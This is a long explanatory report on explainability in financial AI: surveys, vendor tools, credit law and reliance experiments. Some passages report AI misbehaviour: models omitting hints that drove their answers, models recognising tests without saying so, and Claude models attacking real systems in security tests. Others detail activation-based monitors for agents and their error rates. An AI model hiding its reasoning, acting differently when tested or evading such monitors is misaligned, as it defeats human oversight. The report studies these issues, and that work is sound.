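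The same caution applies to the survey's forecast, in which 76% of executives expected AI to make autonomous credit or risk decisions at scale within five years, and 10% said their banks already used it that way. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports the first figure as 76% of banks, but the respondents were individuals, and several may work for the same bank. The British regulators found much less autonomy among AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks themselves. Only 2% of firms in their full survey had deployed agents with broad autonomy, and at most 9% used or planned to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as approving customer outcomes. The two surveys don't contradict each other, because they use different definitions and time horizons, but firms' plans for the next year are better evidence than executives' expectations for 2031.

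### Thirty-four people who have used the methods

Surveys of firms reveal little about what people do with an explanation once they have it. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners to describe a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. The results, published in July 2026, include these answers, of which each person could choose several:

| Question | Answer | People | Share |
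|---|---|---|---|
| What was the goal? | Enhancing trust | 20 | 58.8% |
| | Understanding patterns in data | 20 | 58.8% |
| | Debugging the model | 18 | 52.9% |
| | Complying with regulations | 3 | 8.8% |
| How did you evaluate the explanations? | Comparison with expert knowledge | 15 | 44.1% |
| | Sanity checks | 13 | 38.2% |
| | Quantitative metrics | 12 | 35.3% |
| | User studies | 4 | 11.8% |
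| What was difficult? | Knowing how to check explanation quality | 15 | 44.1% |
| | Explaining the results to end users | 15 | 44.1% |
| | Fitting explanations into workflows | 13 | 38.2% |
| | Choosing the method's settings | 9 | 26.5% |

Only four people ran a user study, so at least 16 of the 20 who wanted to enhance trust did not. They may have had good reason to think their explanations were faithful, but they had little systematic evidence of how the explanations affected trust. A user study that only asked whether people liked an explanation would not establish its effect on trust either.

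Most of the 34 respondents were satisfied nonetheless. Fifteen said the methods had helped significantly and 11 that they had helped moderately. Since 15 respondents did not know how to check an explanation's quality, at least seven of them must be among the 26 who found the methods helpful. They may have been right, because even a doubtful explanation can lead an engineer to a real fault. But someone might also call an explanation helpful because it was reassuring, and the reassurance might be false. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge this risk, citing earlier evidence that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand.

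They also acknowledge that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to respond. With only 34 respondents, the estimates would be imprecise even if the sample had been random. The 58.8% who sought trust would be compatible with a true share of about 42% to 74%, and the 11.8% who ran user studies with a true share of about 5% to 27%. Some respondents were researchers, although the paper sometimes calls them all "practitioners", so the figures do not describe industry alone.

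Only three respondents (8.8%) mentioned compliance, perhaps because of the mix of people surveyed. In interviews for *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, people who work at banks and AI vendors attributed much of the demand for explanations to regulators. A survey of bank compliance staff would presumably produce a much higher figure, and neither figure would apply to all companies.

The respondents named 40 methods they had used, including 16 kinds of feature attribution. Some variety is reasonable, since a method designed for images may be useless for loan records, but eight respondents said they had not known which method to choose.

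### New methods and few tests on people

Academic research gives practitioners limited help in choosing a method. Moshkovitz and colleagues also examined 617 papers on explainability from 2023 and 2024 at the leading machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% included a user study and only 11% formally defined what their explanations were supposed to achieve.

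The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. That is accurate enough to conclude that most papers propose new methods. The 11% figure for user studies is less certain, because a few wrong answers in every hundred would change it considerably, and 25 checks spread over 20 questions are too few to measure the model's accuracy on the user-study question. The count also leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common, so it describes machine learning researchers, who invent most of the methods, rather than the whole field.

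Research has also moved away from the tools most practitioners use. Feature attribution was the subject of 18% of the papers, but 24 of the 34 survey respondents (70.6%) had used it. The most common subject, at 31%, was concept-based explanation, which tries to identify meaningful ideas inside a model instead of scoring its inputs.

From the two surveys, the paper argues that researchers should put less effort into new methods and more into deciding what an explanation is for and how to test it. It does not call for a halt to new methods, and it exempts research that studies the inside of models mainly for scientific reasons. It answers three objections:

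- *The existing methods are too flawed to build on.* Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that foundations need not consist of theorems about today's methods. Clear goals and tests would apply to future methods too.
- *New methods help practitioners sooner.* They accept that quick experiments can be useful, but expect clear principles to produce larger and more lasting gains and to save work on dead ends.
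- *Theory can follow practice, as it did in deep learning.* They reply that deep learning researchers could see their progress, because predictions became measurably more accurate. Explainability has no comparable measure, so more methods are likely to add to the confusion.

The reply about deep learning is the most convincing, and their own survey supports it. If 15 of 34 experienced users don't know how to check an explanation, those 15 can hardly tell whether this year's method is better than last year's. The reply about speed is more of a prediction. A bank that has to explain its refusals now can't wait for a theory, and engineers who use explanations for debugging can already test them by changing the model.

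For other uses, the paper recommends measuring whether explanations help people perform a specific task, rather than asking whether people find them plausible or satisfying. It also suggests supplementing these studies with cheaper automated scores, but only after researchers have checked that the scores predict task performance. For example, a bank that wanted to judge explanations by their stability between runs would first have to show that loan officers make better decisions when explanations are more stable.

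The checklist for researchers at the end of the paper gives "helps trust" as an example of a claim that is too vague. A bank could instead make the testable claim that officers who see the explanations will overrule more of the model's wrong refusals, but no more of its correct ones, than officers who see only the score.

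## What companies report about their own explanation tools and research

Companies' own publications explain their tools in far more detail than a survey can, but each company decides what to publish. The car insurer whose influence calculation kept returning outliers described the problem to Bhatt and colleagues anonymously, and few firms would publicize such a result. What counts as success also depends on a tool's purpose. A tool meant to win users' trust can succeed commercially without being faithful to the model. A tool that helps engineers diagnose faults has to lead them to real faults often enough to be worth their time, and one that raises an alarm has to catch the dangerous cases without flagging too many harmless ones.

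### Toolkits for models that score and classify

In 2019 and 2020, five large technology companies released software for explaining models. IBM, Microsoft and Meta (then Facebook) published open-source libraries, while Google and Amazon built their tools into paid cloud services.

| Toolkit | What it computed | Main users |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's AI Explainability 360 | Readable rules, similar past cases, contrasts with other outcomes, SHAP and LIME | Developers, domain experts and people affected by a decision |
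| Microsoft's InterpretML | Interpretable models, plus SHAP and LIME for other models | Data scientists |
| Meta's Captum | Scores for the inputs, layers and single units of neural networks | Developers and researchers |
| Google's Explainable AI | Shapley values and gradient-based scores | Customers' development teams |
| Amazon's SageMaker Clarify | SHAP scores and measures of bias | Customers' development teams |

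IBM gave the most attention to different audiences. In its worked example about home loans, the data scientist saw rules that described the whole model, the loan officer saw similar past applicants, and the applicant saw what would have had to be different for the decision to change. This division is sensible, but the example only shows what a bank could display, not whether seeing similar applicants helps a loan officer make better decisions.

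Microsoft's main contribution was the Explainable Boosting Machine, an interpretable model that adds up one curve for each input and a few tables for pairs of inputs. With income and debt, its score is

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + f_1(\text{income}) + f_2(\text{debt}) + f_{12}(\text{income}, \text{debt})$$

where $\beta_0$ is a fixed starting value. Engineers can plot every term, and the plots are the model itself, so they are faithful by construction. The last term also displays something that SHAP hid in the two-input example, namely that low income raises the risk much more when the applicant has debts. Correlated inputs remain a problem, because the model may divide their effect between them arbitrarily.

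Google warned in its documentation that feature attributions describe individual predictions and may not apply to the whole model. It added that they don't always show whether a fault comes from the model or from its training data. These limits are acceptable in a diagnostic tool, because an engineer can go on to test both the model and the data.

Amazon's service also used attributions to monitor models in use. It could rank the inputs by their SHAP scores on live data, compare that ranking with the one from training data, and alert the customer if the similarity fell below 0.90, where 1 means the same order. If debt overtook income as the most important input to a loan model, someone would investigate. The cause might be harmless, such as a new group of applicants with larger debts, and a model could be bad from the start without triggering the alert.

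### Reasons that a model writes for itself

A language model can write a reason for any answer, so a team can get an explanation without computing one. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Engineers can read this text to find where a model went wrong, and companies can search it automatically for signs of trouble. Both uses depend on the text mentioning what actually led to the answer.

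In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's chain of thought reveals what influenced its answer. They gave two models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. On average across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

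This design is strong because the researchers knew what had changed the answer, which nobody knows in ordinary use. But planted hints are an unusual kind of influence, and a model may have to write down more of its reasoning when a task requires a long calculation. Even when a model doesn't mention the hint, the reasons it gives may still have played a part in its answer. A bank could run a similar test on its own system by adding an irrelevant note to an application, such as "the branch manager expects a refusal", and checking whether the decision changes and whether the written reasons mention the note.

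Both models are now old, but there is little reason to think the problem has gone away. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much more capable than earlier Claude models of solving problems without writing out the reasoning. OpenAI likewise reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

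Source citations avoid part of this difficulty. If a bank's assistant tells a loan officer that the bank lends at most four and a half times an applicant's income, and links to the lending policy, the officer can open the policy and check. If the limit is there, the officer has good reason to believe the claim, however the assistant arrived at it. The link doesn't prove that the assistant used the policy or looked for a newer version. And an officer who never opens the links is trusting the assistant just because it provides them, which a worse assistant could do just as easily.

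### Judging written explanations by the thousand

Companies that generate text explanations in large numbers cannot have people check each one. For *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine people about how they judge such explanations: five research scientists at large technology companies, two professors and two doctoral students. Three had not evaluated explanations and drew on similar work, such as judging translations or summaries.

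All nine said that automated scores, often produced by another AI model acting as a judge, were becoming a popular way to measure quality. In industry they were almost always the default, because teams had to work quickly and could rarely wait for human ratings. One professor's group had people rate a small part of the data and compared their ratings with the automated ones, which tests whether the automated scores are reliable enough to use on the rest. An industry participant described a looser procedure: "We usually sample examples, which is not very satisfactory."

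The interviewees agreed less about what the scores should measure. Five named factual accuracy, and others mentioned relevance, clarity or logical consistency. Several found it hard to tell what a score meant or whether it was right. One said, "if the score is aligned with my judgment, then I trust it." This test works only if the person's own judgement is sound, as with the feature attributions that Bhatt and colleagues studied. Experts complained to Fresz and colleagues that XAI adds a second black box, and the judge that scores the explanation could be seen as a third.

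Hossain and colleagues then built a tool that displays three automated scores for a model's answers to questions about images:

- *Visual fidelity* is the share of the explanation's claims about the image that a second model confirms.
- *Concept attribution* is the share of relevant things in the image that the explanation mentions.
- *Contrastiveness* measures how strongly the explanation supports the model's answer compared with the other options. The software hides the answer options in the explanation, estimates how strongly the remaining text supports each one, and divides the estimate for the model's answer by the total.

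One question was about the relationship between a cow and a sheep. The model answered that they benefit each other, but the correct answer was that they compete. Its explanation supported the wrong answer with a strength of 0.915 and the right one with 0.995, so contrastiveness was 0.915 / (0.915 + 0.995), or about 0.48. That low score correctly indicated a muddled explanation. Concept attribution was a perfect 1.00, because the text mentioned both animals.

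Another question was which of two solutions had the higher concentration of green particles. The model wrongly answered that they were equal, and its explanation received the maximum contrastiveness score of 1.00. The score is higher when an explanation supports the model's answer, whatever that answer is. A company that displayed only high-scoring explanations would be selecting for persuasiveness, even when the answer was wrong.

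None of the three scores measures faithfulness. The model chose its answer first and then used that answer to write the explanation, so the explanation couldn't have influenced the answer. The explanation might still describe the real cause of the answer, but comparing it with the image or the answer can't show whether it does.

The tool is meant to help developers diagnose problems. The researchers tested it on 16 people, mostly doctoral students, who looked for bad explanations or doubtful scores before an imagined product launch. Each participant spent ten minutes with the tool and ten with a simpler, spreadsheet-style display of the same kinds of information. They flagged an average of 2.44 examples with the tool and 1.69 with the spreadsheet, a difference of 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 1.47). Nobody independently checked whether the flagged examples were faulty, so the tool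 may have made people better at finding problems or just more inclined to suspect them. Participants' trust in the automated scores did not differ significantly between the two displays.

### An alarm that reads the model's internal activity

Another approach examines the numbers inside a model rather than the text it writes. Hariom Tatsat and Ariye Shater, quantitative analysts at Barclays, developed such a method for AI agents. An agent repeatedly chooses between answering from information it already has and calling a *tool*, such as a search of customer records or a program that sends an email. It might state an applicant's debt without looking it up, or send a refusal letter that nobody approved. Ordinary logs record these mistakes only after they happen.

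Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe a monitor that acts earlier:

1. Just before each action, the monitor records the model's *activations*, the numbers that pass between its layers, and averages them over the last 32 pieces of text.
2. A *sparse autoencoder*, a separate neural network, converts the activations into a long list of features, most of which are zero at any one time. Some features respond to recognisable topics, such as passwords.
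3. Two simple classifiers, called *probes*, read the list. One estimates whether the task needs a tool, and the other whether the next tool action carries a low, medium or high risk.
4. The system compares the estimates with what the agent is about to do, and lets the action proceed, sends it to a person or blocks it.

The first probe calculates

$$p(\text{tool needed}) = \sigma(w^{\top} z + b)$$

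where $z$ is the list of features, $w$ contains a weight for each feature, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. In one example, the probability was 0.88 when a user requested Tesla's income statement and 0.20 on a follow-up turn that needed no new data.

The analysts tested the probes on two openly available models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, with a public dataset of agents' tasks. Their results look different beside a monitor that always gives the most common answer, a comparison that follows from their published counts:

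| | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-need probe correct | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 51.5% | 50.9% |
| Risk probe correct | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Always answering "low risk" | 88.8% | 86.7% |
| High-risk actions rated high | 49 of 69 | 61 of 89 |

The tool-need probe clearly detects something. The risk probe's 90% is much less impressive, because nearly nine in ten actions were low-risk. The probe is still useful because it caught about seven in ten high-risk actions (last row), while a monitor that always answered "low" would have caught none. But it rated 17 of GPT-OSS's 69 high-risk actions and 21 of Gemma's 89 as low, which is too many for a bank to rely on it alone to stop unauthorised payments.

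The definition of risk is also narrow. The analysts classified actions by keyword, so logging in or sending a message counted as high-risk, while looking something up usually counted as low-risk. If an agent looked up the wrong applicant's debts and refused a loan because of them, the mistaken lookup would have counted as low-risk.

The most relevant result for catching skipped lookups comes from a replay of 760 tasks with GPT-OSS, which failed to call a tool on 34% of the steps that needed one. The probe flagged about three-quarters of these failures. That is close to its success rate on all steps that needed a tool, so it did not do worse when the agent made a mistake. It also wrongly indicated a need for a tool on 225 of the 966 test steps that required none. An employee who had to review every such warning might soon start dismissing them.

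Without retraining, the probes were less consistent on a second public test. The tool-need probe matched the correct answer 88% of the time for GPT-OSS and 78% for Gemma. Gemma's own actions were correct 88% of the time, so the probe was wrong more often than the agent it was monitoring. The probe could still help if it and Gemma made different mistakes. Tatsat and Shater conclude that the probes need to be recalibrated for a new set of tools.

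Probes that read the raw activations predicted better on the main dataset than the method's features, but the analysts preferred the features because an auditor can look up which ones triggered an alarm. Whether this is worth the loss of accuracy depends on how informative the features are. For Gemma, the strongest signs of risk were features about passwords and logins, which makes sense. For GPT-OSS, the top five included one that a language model had labelled "motivation / overcoming challenges", which would do little to help an auditor understand why a payment was blocked.

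The analysts also set the most important features to zero to see whether the tool-need probe's decisions changed. For GPT-OSS, zeroing ten features reversed four of ten decisions, while for Gemma, zeroing 200 reversed only one of ten. This is evidence about what the probe relies on, but as the analysts acknowledge, it doesn't establish that the same features cause the agent to call a tool.

Tatsat and Shater (2025) called this kind of research "the most intuitive and transparent way to understand LLM behavior" in *Beyond the Black Box*, an earlier paper of the same title. The later results support a more modest claim, and the analysts deserve credit for publishing the comparison in which their preferred version did worse. The trade publication Risk.net covered their work in October 2026. Mannix (2026) calls it a "research setup" in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go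 rogue*, and the two analysts discuss it in a podcast presented by Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026), *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*. The published tests show what a bank's researchers are studying, but they don't show that the monitor protects any of the bank's customers.

### Anthropic's turn to nearer-term safety

AI developers can examine their own models more closely than any bank can, but they too have scaled back their ambitions. For years, the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team was to explain the company's models completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts work together. Lindsey reported on 3 December 2026 that the team now focuses on work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, because a complete explanation had proved difficult and Anthropic needed help with current problems. Google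 DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Two of the team's aims are to detect unwanted behaviour that a model's written reasoning doesn't mention and to establish why such behaviour happened. For example, the team has investigated incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems during security tests. Neither aim requires the public to trust Claude more, but a company that explains its own incidents has an interest in how the explanation sounds.

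One of the methods describes a language model's activations in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The closer the reconstruction is to the original, the more information about the activation the description must contain.

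Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. This matters because a model that behaves well when it detects a test may behave differently in real use. The researchers confirmed the cases they present with other methods. This was necessary because the training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so a description could include a plausible but false detail as long as the second copy could still reconstruct the activation.

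The method also did well in a test where the researchers already knew what was wrong. They trained a model to misbehave and had AI agents investigate it, and agents with access to the descriptions did better than those without. This is stronger evidence than a convincing case study, because a wrong diagnosis would have counted as a failure. They also released their code and trained versions for open models, so outsiders can test the method, though not on Claude itself.

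Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools of this kind, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The admission is credible because Anthropic sells the models and would benefit from claiming otherwise.

Most banks could not build such a monitor for the models they buy. Unlike Kernel SHAP, these methods need the model's activations, which suppliers of closed models generally do not provide. A bank that uses Claude for customer service can run its own tests on what Claude writes and does, but it has to rely on Anthropic's monitors, and on what Anthropic chooses to report about them, for anything that depends on the model's internal activity.

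## What laws, courts and supervisors require companies to explain

Anthropic can choose what it reports about its monitors, but in many countries a bank that refuses a loan has to give reasons. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people, and only three named compliance as a goal of their explanations, yet the law determines much of what a refused applicant gets to see. Data protection and credit laws give applicants information they can act on. Supervisors' guidance on models mostly concerns what the bank should know, and applicants rarely see the results.

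### A refused phone contract

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, such as a refusal of credit. If a company makes such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. They are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in the regulation's preamble.

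The Court of Justice of the European Union settled this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. Relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had apparently rated her as not creditworthy.

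An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law by not explaining the assessment properly. The company sent CK nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the company had already done enough. CK went to court again, and the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what she was entitled to. The Court of Justice answered on 27 February 2025, more than five years after the first judgment.

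The Court held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must let her see which of her data the company used. The company can't omit it because the calculation is complex. A complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because a person could not easily understand it. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how much different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, a method devised partly to help people contest decisions under the GDPR.

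The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. The statement about equal weights was easy to understand, but it may not have described the calculation that led to the refusal. If the Vienna court finds that the two results differed, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain why.

It is less clear how CK could check such an explanation. The Vienna court worried that a company could give false information without anyone noticing. Its expert therefore wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value, along with a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could verify the calculation. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's proposal. It held that a company that wants to protect trade secrets or other people's data must show the information to a regulator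 or court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also held that Austria could not exclude trade secrets from disclosure as a general rule. A person who receives an explanation may therefore have to go to court before a judge can check whether it is true.

The duty to explain fell on the company that produced the score. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had already held that producing a score can be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. A vendor that scores a bank's applicants may therefore owe them an explanation too.

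The European Commission has since proposed changes to the GDPR, including its article on automated decisions. *The Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that member states dropped the change to that article from a draft compromise. The European Parliament was still considering the wider proposal in August 2026, according to Kowalski's *AI Act* (2026).

### The AI Act and its delayed duties

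The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Under *Article 13* in the European Commission's text of the act, the company that develops such a system (the provider) must make it transparent enough for the company that uses it (the deployer) to interpret its output. The provider's instructions must state the system's accuracy and known risks. Where appropriate, they must also describe the training data and how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

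Banks that buy their models often lack this information, which could give them better grounds for trust than a SHAP chart. The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a vendor may not have to build an explanation tool.

*Article 86* in the Commission's text lets the people affected ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions a company bases on the system's output, so it can apply when a loan officer reads the score and then decides. The GDPR right described above covers only fully automated decisions. Article 86 does not apply where EU law already provides a right to an explanation.

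Article 13 was due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and similar uses, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by then do not have to meet the new requirements unless their design changes significantly. A bank could therefore still be using a credit model in 2028 without the instructions Article 13 requires.

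The legislators did not postpone Article 86, which applies from 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. It is unclear whether anyone can use it yet, because the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply to credit scoring until December 2027, according to the amended timetable reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. A bank could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the act's list of high-risk uses, and that the legislators kept its date when they changed the others. For a fully automated refusal, the GDPR is the safer basis for a complaint.

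### American reasons and supervisors' guidance

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require lenders to give refused applicants the specific principal reasons for the decision, or to tell them they can request these. Lenders cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, whether a person or a model made the decision. The lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, and the act does not give applicants the right to have a person review the decision.

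Unlike these legal duties, supervisors' guidance on how banks should manage their models is not binding. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They also withdrew a 1997 document on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Company documents that still cite SR 11-7 as current are out of date.

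The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law. Explanations are a small part of the guidance, which mentions "interpretability measures" as one way to check whether a model's design is sound, alongside comparison with other models. It covers in more detail how to compare predictions with outcomes, for instance by checking which borrowers defaulted.

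The guidance also covers vendors' models, and advises banks to understand them and monitor their accuracy even when they cannot see the code. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them. A bank that used a language model to decide on loans would therefore have no specific guidance from this document on validating the model, but would still have to give accurate reasons to applicants it refused.

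Canada's banking and insurance supervisor, OSFI, explicitly includes AI in its Guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. OSFI expects banks and insurers to match their controls to each model's risk.

In Britain, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, collects examples of good practice and areas for improvement. It draws on the FCA's supervision of firms, its contacts with industry and the programmes in which it helps firms test AI. The examples help firms judge their own practice but give refused applicants no new rights. Those applicants have to rely on British data protection law, which also provides for information and human review. The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling does not bind British courts because it came after Britain left the EU.

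### One refused loan under the rules

In this example, the bank's model, with no human involved, refuses the applicant who earns £30,000. We apply the European and American rules to the same figures. The bank's file contains the feature attribution from the first example, with scores for income, debt and time with one employer.

The bank could try to comply with the GDPR by sending the applicant this chart. The chart identifies the data used but does not show what would have changed the decision or whom the bank compared the applicant with. A court might not find it intelligible enough. A short letter would be safer. In it, the bank could explain that it considered the applicant's income, debts and time with one employer, found the income too low for the debts, and would have approved the loan at an income of £45,000.

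Even in this letter, the bank can choose which of several possible changes to mention. It could leave out an embarrassing one, such as a different postcode, although the applicant should still be able to find out that the bank used the postcode.

An American lender could give two reasons from Regulation B's sample notice, "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and "excessive obligations in relation to income". It would not have to mention the £45,000. The lender could use attribution scores to choose these reasons, but would need a suitable reference group. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests comparing the applicant either with people who only just qualified or with all applicants. In the earlier example with two inputs, a comparison with refused applicants made an income of £30,000 look like an advantage, so a notice based on that comparison would have left out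 income.

None of these messages shows that the refusal was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues identified three kinds of evidence that would be stronger grounds for overturning it, and the law helps with only some of them:

| Ground for objecting | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The bank recorded the wrong debt | The applicant can get a copy of the data and have it corrected | If the lender used a credit report, the applicant can get a free copy and dispute errors |
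| The bank overlooked a signed contract for a better-paid job | The applicant can present it and ask for a person to intervene | The applicant can ask the lender to reconsider or apply again, but has no right to a review under the credit act |
| Equally good models would have approved the loan | No specific right to have the bank train other models | No specific right to have the lender train other models |

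The explanation mainly helps the applicant decide which of these rights to use. If the letter mentions debts of £20,000 and the applicant owes £2,000, the applicant knows to dispute the figure. The letter helps much less when the data are correct but the model has misjudged the applicant.

### What legal experts thought of standard explanations

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts whether several explanations of an automated credit decision would satisfy the GDPR. The explanations included SHAP scores and contrastive explanations, which present similar cases with a different outcome. Nine experts completed a questionnaire, and the researchers conducted six follow-up interviews.

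The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Their judgments on compliance were mixed, and the researchers could not conclude that any of the methods complied. The experts' judgments depended closely on whether an explanation would help people exercise their rights. The Court of Justice took the same approach in CK's case. The researchers designed their study before that ruling, while the AI Act was still a draft.

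Nine hand-picked experts may not judge these methods as lawyers in general would, and a court might disagree with all of them. The experts may also have wanted more detail than an applicant would. But if people who work on AI and law find an explanation hard to follow, most applicants probably will too.

### Explaining so that people can object

A bank writing to an applicant about its decision can try to gain their trust by choosing facts that make the decision look reasonable. If it wants the applicant to be able to object, it has to include facts that might count against the decision, such as a doubtful input or a debt it may have recorded wrongly. These two purposes conflict if the decision is unsound, but otherwise the same letter can serve both.

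State and colleagues quote an example from European data protection regulators' guidelines, in which a lender refuses a loan because of a credit score. The lender has to explain the score and the reasons behind it. It also tells the applicant that scoring "helps them make fair and responsible lending decisions", and that it regularly tests its methods to keep them fair, effective and unbiased. An applicant can't do much with the last two statements, because a lender with a worse model could make them too. The test results would be more useful.

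A reassuring explanation can easily go unchallenged. If the phone operator had accepted CK as a customer, she would have had little reason to doubt what Dun & Bradstreet told her about her score.

Critics doubt that the right to an explanation changes much in practice. An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited effect because the GDPR's right overshadows it and because it covers only high-risk systems that may harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A manual for Austria's Ministry of Social Affairs (2025) notes that Article 86 contains no detailed instructions on how companies should comply. A company could therefore send a vague paragraph and consider its duty fulfilled. The two-line American notice shows even more clearly how little a compliant explanation may contain.

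BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, defends the right but shares some of this concern, warning that without clear guidelines, explanations could become "a purely formal obligation". BEUC wants companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, to give reasons if they refuse to explain one, and to include enough information in explanations for people to recognise a breach of the law and complain about it. The paper quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski: "If one has a right to correction, one needs to see errors."

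BEUC adds that companies will be less inclined to use discriminatory criteria if they have to disclose them. This argument is persuasive because disclosure could deter companies even if most applicants never read their explanations. But somebody has to check that the explanations are true, and CK still had no proper explanation after five years of litigation.

BEUC also hopes that explanations will reveal whether a company trained its system on biased data or failed to validate it. The explanation given to one applicant will rarely show either, because discrimination usually becomes visible only when someone compares many applicants. Regulators can make that comparison more easily, and the GDPR lets them demand all the information they need from a company. An applicant's complaint could prompt an investigation that the applicant couldn't carry out alone.

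## Experiments on whether explanations produce justified trust

A regulator can check whether a bank's explanations are true, but testing whether they help people make better decisions takes an experiment. Researchers show explanations to some people and not others, then count the mistakes in each group. They need to count both *over-reliance*, which means following a wrong recommendation, and *under-reliance*, which means rejecting a right one.

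### One hundred loan applications

Suppose that an AI system recommends approving or refusing each of 100 loan applications, that 80 of its recommendations are right, and that a loan officer makes the final decisions. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 80) | 64 | 70 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 20) | 10 | 16 |
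| Total recommendations followed | 74 | 86 |
| Correct final decisions | 74 | 74 |
| Under-reliance | 16 of 80 (20%) | 10 of 80 (12.5%) |
| Over-reliance | 10 of 20 (50%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |

With only two options, an officer who rejects a wrong recommendation makes the right decision. The officer is therefore right 74 times without explanations (64 + 10) and 74 times with them (70 + 4). Agreement with the AI rises from 74 cases to 86, which a bank could easily mistake for success. But the officer follows six more wrong recommendations as well as six more correct ones, so the number of right decisions stays the same. The AI alone would have been right 80 times.

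The general formula is

$$\text{share of correct decisions} = a(1-u) + (1-a)(1-o)$$

where $a$ is the share of recommendations that are right, $u$ is the rate of under-reliance and $o$ is the rate of over-reliance. An officer who follows every recommendation has $u = 0$ and $o = 1$, and is right exactly as often as the AI. To do better, the officer has to catch more wrong recommendations than the number of right ones they reject. In the table, the officer catches 10 and rejects 16 without explanations, and catches 4 and rejects 10 with them.

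A useful explanation would help the officer tell right recommendations from wrong ones. If the officer followed 70 right recommendations and only 6 wrong ones, 84 decisions would be correct, more than the AI would get right alone. The officer would agree with the AI 76 times, hardly more often than without explanations.

These counts don't show whether the advice changed anybody's mind. If the officer would have reached the right decision in 60 of the 64 cases anyway, the AI corrected only four mistakes. Many experiments therefore ask people to decide before they see the advice and again afterwards. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used overall counts like those in the table. Another ten measured how often people who first disagreed with the AI switched to its advice when it was right and resisted it when it was wrong.

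### Data scientists who misread the charts

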